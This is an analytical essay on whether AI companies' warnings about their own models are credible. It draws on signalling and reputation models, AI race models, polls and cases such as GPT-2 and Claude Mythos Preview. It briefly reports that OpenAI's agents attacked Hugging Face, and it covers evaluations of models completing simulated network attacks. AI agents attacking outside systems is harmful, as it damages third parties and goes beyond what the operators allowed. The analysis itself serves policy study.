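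The February programme is the best evidence that OpenAI was not purely imitating, because it came before the launch that OpenAI would have been copying. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published on 16 April, before Altman's criticism, set out the principle that defenders should get broad access, but that access should grow with trust and safeguards. Altman's complaint about keeping AI in a few hands is consistent with that principle, but his mockery of Anthropic's warning is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own High rating.

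OpenAI also had a model about as good at hacking as Mythos. Axios reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten runs, and Mythos did so in three of ten. No earlier model had completed it. Two models with the same 25% chance of success would differ by at least one run about four times in five, so the test gives no reason to rank one above the other. OpenAI therefore had its own reasons to restrict GPT-5.5-Cyber, though these results came too late to explain the release of GPT-5.4-Cyber.

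Even sincere agreement adds little evidence if OpenAI became cautious because it had read Anthropic's findings.

A company may also restrict a model because a government asked it to. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organisations at the US government's request. OpenAI called the step temporary and said it didn't want such government control to become the norm. Because the government asked for the limit, it is poor evidence of how dangerous OpenAI itself thought the models were.

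OpenAI's internal plans would help settle the question. If staff had decided before Mythos to restrict GPT-5.4-Cyber, imitation could explain at most the timing of the announcement. Outsiders could test whether the restricted version gives attackers help that they can't get from the public one. If it doesn't, the restriction protects nobody and is mainly a label. They could also check whether OpenAI turns away rich customers who fail its vetting.

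Judging by the public evidence, OpenAI probably decided on the policy independently, but Anthropic's launch may have influenced when and how prominently OpenAI announced the next step.

### What companies hide from each other

Rivals also read what companies tell investors, which can make companies say less. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) examines a firm that needs to raise money and knows more about itself than outsiders do. Investors see the financing terms it chooses, and so does a second party, such as a competitor, which then reacts.

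Suppose Larch is equally likely to be strong or weak, and investors will pay exactly what they expect it to earn. Alder speeds up if it thinks Larch is more than 60% likely to be strong.

| Larch's type | Earnings if Alder carries on as usual | Earnings if Alder speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 6 |
| Weak | 4 | 3 |

If Larch proves that it is strong, Alder speeds up and investors pay 6. If strong and weak types choose the same bland terms, Alder still sees a 50% chance that Larch is strong and carries on as usual, so investors pay 7, the average of 10 and 4. Even a strong Larch therefore prefers to stay vague. But if Alder sped up whenever it put that chance above 40%, staying vague would bring in only 4.5, the average of 6 and 3, and a strong Larch would rather prove its strength.

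Gertner and colleagues found that the reasonable equilibria are those that give the firm the highest average earnings before it pays its investors. Often these are all pooling equilibria. The result depends on the rival's reaction affecting the firm's earnings. If Alder would do the same thing whatever it learned, Larch would have no reason to hide its strength from Alder.

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev described a related problem in *Feigning Weakness* (2010). In a crisis, a strong country wants its enemy to recognise its strength and back down. But if war breaks out, the strong country does better against an enemy that underestimated it and prepared too little. It may therefore act weak, even though this gives up the chance of a better deal. His result depends on surprise being valuable, so it wouldn't hold if the enemy couldn't make use of knowing the country's true strength.

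An AI company that is far ahead could understate its model's abilities to keep rivals from speeding up. To outsiders, this would look the same as understating the model's dangers to avoid regulation. The first motive is weaker if rivals are already working as fast as they can.

A company's willingness to share a breakthrough may also change over time. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, modelled two firms working on a two-stage project whose first stage might be impossible. A firm that discloses a solution to the first stage claims the reward for it, but lets its rival start on the second stage too. In the model, firms disclose solutions they find early and hide those they find late, because by then a rival that has had no success may be about to give up.

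Suppose each stage is worth 10, the rival is about to quit, and there is a 20% chance that it has secretly solved the first stage. Disclosing brings in an expected 10 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 for the first stage, plus 5 for an even chance at the second, for a total of 14. Staying quiet brings in 20 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 18. This result depends on firms being able to hide both their successes and their decision to quit. A large AI company could hardly quit unnoticed, and it can announce what a model does without explaining how to build it, so the result may not apply to such companies.

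### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race more dangerous?

Rivals can also learn from a danger claim how close the race is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked whether teams racing to build a powerful AI become more reckless when they know how capable each team is. In their model, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. If the winner's safety is 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster.

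Suppose Larch and Alder both know that Larch's capability is 0.1 higher, and each values a safe win by its rival half as much as a safe win of its own. If Larch chose a safety of 0.6, Alder could overtake it with a safety just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.5 to Alder, and losing would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To keep Alder from overtaking it, Larch has to reduce its safety to 0.2. Alder would then need a safety below 0.1 to win, which is worth no more to it than losing (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1), so it doesn't try. If Larch's known lead were smaller, it would have to reduce its safety further.

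Solving the model for two teams with these values gives the following chances of disaster, when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere in the range shown:

| What each team knows | Capability from 0 to 3 | Capability from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 8% | 78% |
| Both teams' | 16% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising conclusion was that when teams' capabilities vary widely, knowing more about them makes the race more dangerous. But when teams differ little and cutting corners can decide the race, a team that already knows its own capability behaves more safely on average if it also learns its rival's. A team that knows it is well ahead doesn't need to cut safety in case its rival is close behind.

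All these numbers depend on the assumptions that safety slows a team down and that the winner alone determines whether disaster strikes. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out another important assumption, that each team makes its choice once and cannot change it. They also cite work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) on how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects spending on safety. Uncertainty matters in that work because capabilities differ. If teams knew they were identical, they would have nothing to learn about each other.

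Real AI companies can change their plans every month. A company can speed up when it sees a rival racing and slow down when it sees a rival slowing down. Openness could then make a race safer by letting companies reward each other's restraint.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Fudenberg and Koh note that Demis Hassabis also voiced support.

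Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

A company that calls for a slowdown is also making a claim about risk, because slowing down costs money. Fudenberg and Koh worked out when companies that care only about profit would want to slow down. In their model, two companies each choose a speed between a complete pause and a full race. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than AI advances in a full race. Whenever the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

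Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profits by about 30% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. If both race, their profits grow by about 20% a year. If both slow to the pace of safety knowledge, which improves half as fast, their profits grow by about 10% a year, but they avoid the disaster. For simplicity, assume the yearly risk from racing is constant and both companies discount future profits by 30% a year.

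| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Value of racing, in years of current profit | Value of pacing, in years of current profit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 5 |

Both companies are better off pacing if the yearly risk is above 10%, but they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable, so two companies may race simply because each expects the other to. When the danger is high enough, racing is not stable, because a company would sometimes do better to pause even if its rival kept going.

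A public call to slow down could therefore help most at intermediate levels of danger, where companies may need only a reason to expect that their rivals will slow down too. It would achieve little at low levels of danger, where each company would gain by breaking an agreement to slow down.

The model's conclusions depend on the disaster ruining both companies. If an accident would bankrupt only the company that caused it, a rival might gain. The case for mutual restraint is therefore stronger when the danger is a loss of control over AI than when it is a lawsuit over one company's product.

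*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule would slow three companies racing to develop AI. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main example, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls by less than it would under the rule.

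Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as an illustration. To make the companies race at the assumed speed, Gan also adjusted how strongly they respond to the prize for finishing first. The example therefore can't prove that competition is what drives real companies, but it shows why one company's promise to slow down is a poor substitute for a rule that binds them all.

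### Can a follower believe a leader?

A company that trails the leader has good reason to distrust a call to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every company loses profit when its rival advances, so each wants its rival to slow down whether or not AI is dangerous. A leader might call for restraint because it fears the dangers of AI or because it wants to keep its lead.

Support for a binding rule is more informative, because the rule would also slow the company that supports it. With the figures above, either company would accept a rule to keep pace with safety only if it estimated the yearly risk at 10% or more. But a leader that expects its rivals to catch up might accept the rule at a lower estimate, to protect its position.

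By this standard, the support for Amodei's essay is weak evidence of how dangerous other companies think AI is. Musk's post committed him to nothing. Altman's promise to admit evaluators was more substantial, but it didn't limit OpenAI's speed. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, that Altman still saw a gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September covers safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it doesn't limit speed either.

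Zuckerberg's dissent is just as hard to interpret. He may think the danger is low, or he may want Meta to have time to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even in the equilibrium where companies pace themselves, the follower always races until it catches up, while the leader eventually pauses to wait for its rival or for safety knowledge. The follower's progress adds no danger because the risk depends only on the most advanced AI. A leader should therefore be willing to stop first if it wants a follower to believe its warnings.

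The follower also needs to know that the leader has stopped. Suppose both companies agree to work at half speed, but each sees the other's progress six months late. A company that secretly worked at full speed would gain three months of full-speed progress before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that longer delays make restraint harder to sustain. Outside evaluators could shorten the delay if they had access to unreleased models and were free to tell a company's rivals when it broke the agreement.

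## How the public, customers and investors respond to repeated warnings

Rival companies can partly judge a danger claim from their own models, but most other people have to rely on their opinion of the company, which depends partly on what happened after its earlier warnings. Polls show how worried people are about AI, but not how much of that worry comes from what the companies say. Economists' models of reputation show how much trust a company should lose after a false alarm.

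### What Americans thought before and after Mythos

Most Americans were already uneasy about AI in early 2026. The table shows results from three surveys: the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), an NBC News poll of registered voters (2026), and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
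|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | About two-thirds said too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March, 1,000 registered voters | Do the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, or the risks the benefits? | 57% said the risks, 34% the benefits |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% said more harm, 34% more good |

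Opinion on these questions hardly moved, although Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. When Quinnipiac repeated its question for a September poll, also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% expected more harm than good. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That is close to Pew's February figure, although the two polls worded the question differently.

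The warnings may have had little effect because people had heard similar ones for years. Or they may have changed opinions that these questions don't measure, since someone can fear a distant catastrophe and still expect AI to be useful at work. Answers to a Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's impact on society did change slightly. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought the impact was negative in September, up from 36% in August. But with 1,277 people in the September sample, chance alone could produce a three-point change.

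The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup and Bentley University. Serazio compares the alarm of 2026 with a March 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others called for a moratorium on more powerful AI. The fall between 2023 and 2025 suggests that each warning does not simply add to the public's fear.

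### Whether people believe the companies

For a Politico poll, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults more directly about the warnings. The poll ran online from 13 to 15 September, days after Coxon resigned and Dario Amodei called for slower development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt, and concludes that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

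The result doesn't quite support that conclusion, because people can think a speaker is sincere without agreeing with him. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that about half of the respondents gave an answer about sincere belief, but its Turkish wording could mean either that executives believe their own warnings or that the respondents believe them. Asking respondents to choose one answer also leaves out Serazio's view that a warning can be both.

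Many Americans do think the danger is real. In the same poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that more than half of adults in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany also saw at least a moderate risk.

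But people can believe in the danger without trusting the companies that warn of it. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% (73 + 74 − 100) must therefore have held both views. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found a similar split in May, when it showed people Musk's statement that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The warning resonated with many of them, but most didn't trust Musk to manage the risk.

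People who distrust a company may believe its warning because they think it has little reason to criticise its own product. Their fears may also come from other sources, such as films, news of the Hugging Face attack or scientists who don't work for AI companies. A poll taken once can't separate these explanations.

These results also don't show whether a warning makes people think a model is more capable, as the advertising argument predicts. Researchers could test this by showing two randomly chosen groups the same report that a model had found flaws in a web browser. One group would also read that the company considered the model too dangerous to release. If that group rated the model better at office work, or offered to pay more for it, the warning itself would have worked as advertising. The researchers could then show people a second and a third warning to see whether the effect wore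 off.

### What people want done about it

Warnings may hurt companies more politically than in their public reputation. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. But when Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. So support for a full pause depends partly on whether the pollster offers a milder choice.

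Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down. A company that exaggerates danger to impress buyers risks adding to this demand, and its warnings may also reach people with the power to act on them. Digi24 reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause in September and argued that if the people developing the technology are clear about it, politicians should be too. That supports Kantrowitz's reply that warnings are a poor way to advertise, at least where regulators are willing to listen.

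### Whether warnings win or lose customers

Americans are using AI more, even as more of them expect it to do harm. In March, 51% told Quinnipiac that they had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Pew found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT in February, up from 34% a year earlier.

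A column in Fast Company argued that AI companies are damaging their brands by reminding customers at every launch how the technology might ruin their lives. It contrasted them with Apple, which didn't launch the iPhone with warnings about what it might do to people's attention. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reported in April that consumers' growing scepticism didn't seem to be changing what AI executives said.

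Rising use shows that bad publicity hasn't driven most customers away, but it may still have affected growth. ChatGPT might have grown faster or more slowly without the warnings. Pew asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons, and 60% named lack of interest as a major one. The other four were privacy, inaccuracy, not knowing how to use a chatbot, and fear of being judged. Pew didn't include danger to society, so the survey can't show how many people avoid chatbots for that reason.

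Businesses with networks to defend may respond differently from consumers, but there is no good evidence about what they buy. The launch of Mythos provides little, because most organisations couldn't buy the model. Better evidence would come from comparing how orders for Anthropic's other models and for a rival's models changed between the weeks before the announcement and the weeks after it. The companies have these figures but little reason to publish them.

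### What investors' money can reveal

The evidence about how investors respond is mostly opinion. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling called the warnings "part fundraising", while Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, thought they might reflect genuine concern. Axios noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion. But investors could also see Anthropic's sales and use its models, so the valuation doesn't show how much the warnings influenced them.

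A columnist in Mint argued, as Marx did, that stories of rogue AI impress investors, partly because people pay more attention to bad news. He added that no single company gets the blame, so the stories don't threaten any one share sale. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit that claim. His own column shows that headlines named OpenAI as the owner of the agents.

Share prices would be better evidence than opinions, but Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it announced Mythos. The obvious substitute is the share prices of cybersecurity companies. Suppose one of them, Rook, is worth $100 a share if AI can't replace its products and $80 if it can. Investors who think there is a 25% chance that AI can replace the products will pay $95. If the price falls to $92 after the AI company Larch announces a powerful hacking model, investors have raised their estimate to 40%.

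The same announcement could also raise Rook's share price, if investors expected frightened customers to buy more protection. If half of all cybersecurity companies lost from the news and half gained, their average share price might not move even though investors believed the announcement. A change in an index of cybersecurity shares is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each company sells. No careful study seems to have accounted for these differences in the case of Mythos. Such a study would also need to allow for other news that day and for anything investors had learned before the announcement.

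Such a study would measure whether investors believe that a model is good at hacking, not whether they think AI endangers humanity. But it could test whether repeated warnings lose their effect, by comparing how far prices moved after the first, second and third. If the movements shrank, investors might have stopped believing the company, or they might have believed the first warning so completely that they learned nothing new from the later ones.

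### What a false alarm should cost

We can calculate the harm from a false alarm in a simple case. Suppose half of all AI companies are honest and half are strategic, and outsiders can't tell which are which. One model in five is dangerous. An honest company warns about every dangerous model, and about the quarter of its harmless models that its tests can't show to be safe. A strategic company warns about every model.

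Each kind of company releases 50 models, of which 10 are dangerous and 40 are harmless. The honest companies issue 20 warnings, half of them about harmless models, and the strategic ones warn about all 50 of their models. Twenty of the 70 warnings are about dangerous models, so a first warning should raise the public's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 29%.

If a company's warning proves unfounded, the chance that the company is honest falls from 50% to 20%, because honest companies issued only 10 of the 50 unfounded warnings. The chance that it would warn about a harmless model is then 85% (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 1). A second warning therefore raises the chance of danger only from 20% to about 23% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85)).

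| What outsiders have seen | Chance that the company is honest | Chance of danger after its next warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 29% |
| One warning that proved right | 50% | 29% |
| One false alarm | 20% | 23% |
| Two false alarms | 6% | 21% |
| One model released without a warning | 100% | 50% |

In this example, when a warning proves wrong, an honest company that was taking a reasonable precaution loses as much trust as a strategic company that made the warning up. A warning that proves right doesn't restore that trust, because both kinds of company always warn about dangerous models. A company can earn trust only by staying silent about a harmless model, which a strategic company never does.

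### How a dishonest company can keep its credibility

A strategic company wouldn't warn about every model. If one release without a warning could convince everyone that the company was honest, it would skip the warning for an unimportant model and save its exaggeration for a more valuable one.

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel models a listener who repeatedly takes advice from someone who may be a friend or an enemy, and who finds out after each decision whether the advice was true. The enemy builds trust by telling the truth while the stakes are low, then lies once he can gain enough to make up for losing his credibility.

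Suppose a reputation for honesty is worth $20 million to Larch's rival Alder. Alder won't risk it for an exaggeration that would bring in $5 million from customers. But if Alder is about to sell shares and the same exaggeration would raise an extra $50 million, it will exaggerate, even if doing so ruins its reputation. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when a company suddenly has much more to gain by exaggerating.

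Sobel's liar can deceive the listener only once, because the listener always learns the truth. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque relaxed this assumption in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), which examines insiders and financial commentators whose private information is sometimes wrong. When a commentator's prediction fails, investors can't tell whether it was a lie or a mistake. A dishonest commentator can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without investors ever being sure of the dishonesty.

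AI companies' tests are also imperfect, and the worse they are, the easier it is to hide a lie among honest mistakes. If honest companies' tests were perfect, they would never raise a false alarm, so a single one would prove that a company was strategic. In the example, honest companies warn about a quarter of harmless models, and a false alarm leaves a 20% chance that the company is honest. If they warned about half of them, it would leave a 33% chance. Better tests would therefore make companies' reputations, as well as their individual warnings, more informative.

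### Why an honest company may hold back a true warning

Outsiders may trust a company less once it issues a warning, before anyone knows whether the warning is right. In the example, honest companies issue 20 of the 70 warnings, so a company that issues one looks 29% likely to be honest, down from 50%.

In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris showed that concern for reputation can make even an honest adviser hide the truth. In his model, the adviser wants the same outcome as the person she advises, but he suspects that she might be biased towards one course of action. If she recommends it, she will look biased, and he will pay less attention to her in future. She may therefore recommend against it, even when her evidence supports it, so that he will believe her later about something more important.

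Larch could face the same choice. Suppose it is honest and finds that this year's model is mildly dangerous. A warning would prevent $10 million of harm to the public. Next year's model has a 20% chance of being much more dangerous. If it is, the authorities could prevent $100 million of harm, but they will act only if they believe the chance of danger is at least 40%.

- If Larch warns this year, it looks 29% likely to be honest. A second warning would then raise the estimated chance of danger to only 24%, so the authorities wouldn't act. Even if events proved the first warning right, the second would raise the estimate to only 29%.
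- If Larch stays silent, and nobody discovers this year's danger, it looks certain to be honest. A warning next year would raise the estimate to 50%, and the authorities would act.

Silence costs the public $10 million this year but prevents an expected $20 million of harm next year (0.2 × $100 million), so a company that cares about the public would hold back a true warning. Readers would eventually notice that honest companies do this and stop being reassured by silence. If honest companies held back every warning, only strategic companies would issue warnings, and a warning would leave the estimated chance of danger at 20%. Morris found that when advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice conveys no information.

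This result depends on what the audience suspects. Larch holds back because people might think it exaggerates. If they were more likely to suspect it of hiding danger, it would have a reason to warn too readily. In the September polls, 26% of Americans called the warnings marketing, while 73% worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. The pressure Morris describes is therefore probably weaker when a company addresses the general public than when it addresses security researchers or investors who are tired of hype.

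### When a successful precaution looks like a false alarm

In these models, people eventually find out whether a warning was right. With AI, that can take years. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction covers a decade, and even if humanity survives the decade, his estimate may still have been right. A distant loss of trust also does little to deter a company. If an exaggeration earns Larch $10 million today and will cost it $15 million in ten years, then at a discount rate of 10% a year, the future loss is equivalent to only about $6 million today. The executives who approved the statement may also have sold their shares by then.

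A company's own safeguards can permanently prevent the public from learning whether a warning was right. In the example, companies issue 70 warnings and 20 of them are right. Suppose safeguards prevent any visible harm from 18 of the 20 dangerous models. The public then sees no harm after 68 of the 70 warnings, although 18 of those 68 models, or 26%, were dangerous.

Careful readers would therefore learn very little from an uneventful release. Their estimate of the chance that the model was dangerous would fall from 29% to 26%, and their estimate of the chance that the company was honest would fall from 29% to 28%. Readers who counted every uneventful release as a false alarm would lower their estimate of the company's honesty to 20%. They would lose trust in a company whose safeguards had worked, while disasters would confirm the warnings of a company with poor safeguards.

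The same problem affects arguments about GPT-2, which critics often cite as the standard false alarm because no disaster followed its release. It will also affect arguments about Mythos. If few criminals ever exploit the kinds of flaws Mythos can find, critics may conclude that Anthropic exaggerated, when defenders may have fixed the flaws first. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox show what the model could find, whether or not anyone was ever attacked. A company that wants credit for a precaution needs to keep this kind of record, such as a list of repaired flaws or of attacks that its filters stopped, because otherwise nobody can tell a successful precaution from a false alarm.

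## How past danger claims held up under outside testing

Old warnings are easier to judge than new ones because outsiders have had time to test them. Four cases have enough evidence to compare: GPT-2 in 2019, the biological safeguards of 2025, Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. For each, the questions are exactly what the company claimed, what evidence it published, who could test the claim, what the testers found, and how long after the claim they found it.

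### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. It released a small version and withheld the full one. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release", and many people remember it that way, but the announcement doesn't contain those words.

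OpenAI published a technical paper, test scores and samples of GPT-2's writing. It had chosen the samples by hand and admitted that a good one usually took a few tries and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. This material was evidence that GPT-2 could write, but not that anyone would misuse it. EFF, a digital rights group, warned that month about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, writes that OpenAI let a few news outlets try a demo, and that some critics called the episode a publicity stunt.

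Over the next nine months, OpenAI released larger and larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of them:

| Release date (2019) | Size (millions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training) | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 | Not reported |
| May | 355 | 6.07 |
| August | 774 | 6.72 |
| November | 1,500 | 6.91 |

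Cornell was one of four research partners that OpenAI chose to study the larger versions of GPT-2 before their release. The partners' results suggest that the model could do much of what OpenAI feared. OpenAI reported in August that in one Cornell test, 72% of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. But a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

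Machine-written text was also hard to filter out. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but a detector with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags if machine-written posts are rare. Suppose a website receives a million posts, a machine wrote 1% of them, and the detector judges 95% of both kinds correctly. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote.

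OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019) and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation. OpenAI found some people discussing misuse, but they had little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from such people was less immediate than OpenAI had thought, but acknowledged that OpenAI couldn't see what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing.

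OpenAI's search for misuse was a weak test of its original warning. The public didn't have the full model during the search, so OpenAI was mostly watching for misuse of versions it had already judged safer. OpenAI was also checking its own claim, although by November it had more reason to find the model harmless than dangerous.

Withholding GPT-2 may have done little to stop others from building it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. A student in Munich decided not to publish his replica, but a group at Brown University published theirs. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release wasn't very useful because the work was so easy to copy, though it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence,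 praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review.

OpenAI's evidence supported its claim about what GPT-2 could write. OpenAI also tentatively forecast misuse, but the harms it described didn't visibly occur in the next nine months. The forecast was therefore premature or wrong, but that doesn't show that OpenAI claimed more danger than its evidence supported.

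In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cited GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" relative to the system's apparent power. The company explained that it used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental tasks, and had treated early models as practice for that moment.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. He said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it. The 2019 announcement supports him, since it lists only ordinary dangers such as fake news and spam. But Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that people building AGI would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research. So practice for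 AGI was probably one of several motives.

Brundage worried about the lesson OpenAI was drawing from GPT-2, because if the model becomes the standard example of needless alarm, people may demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company holds anything back. Willison (2024) reports that Clark drew a different lesson. Five years after GPT-2, Clark still wanted governments to monitor AI's effects and measure its progress, but he urged great caution about giving them powers that nobody could later take back.

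### Biological risk in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards against biological weapons, and both said they didn't know whether their models needed them.

Anthropic acted first, in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy required added safeguards unless it could show that a model was far enough below that threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for them. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic added that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

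Anthropic didn't apply the stronger safeguards to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, because its results were far below the threshold. Outsiders could therefore learn something from the designation about how the two models differed.

OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs programs for its users. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated the agent as High risk for biology and chemistry, while conceding that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI warned that its tests might miss abilities that better prompting would bring out. The tests could also overstate the agent's abilities, because it could look up answers online instead of working them out.

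Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought releasing the system without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Soon afterwards, OpenAI applied the same label to GPT-5's reasoning model, in almost the same words. A precaution that a company applies to every new flagship model may still be sensible, but it no longer helps readers tell those models apart.

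The best outside test of whether such models help novices is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

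The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that block dangerous requests in the public versions. Those filters make such a test hard for ordinary researchers to run.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

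Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain both.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have done better.

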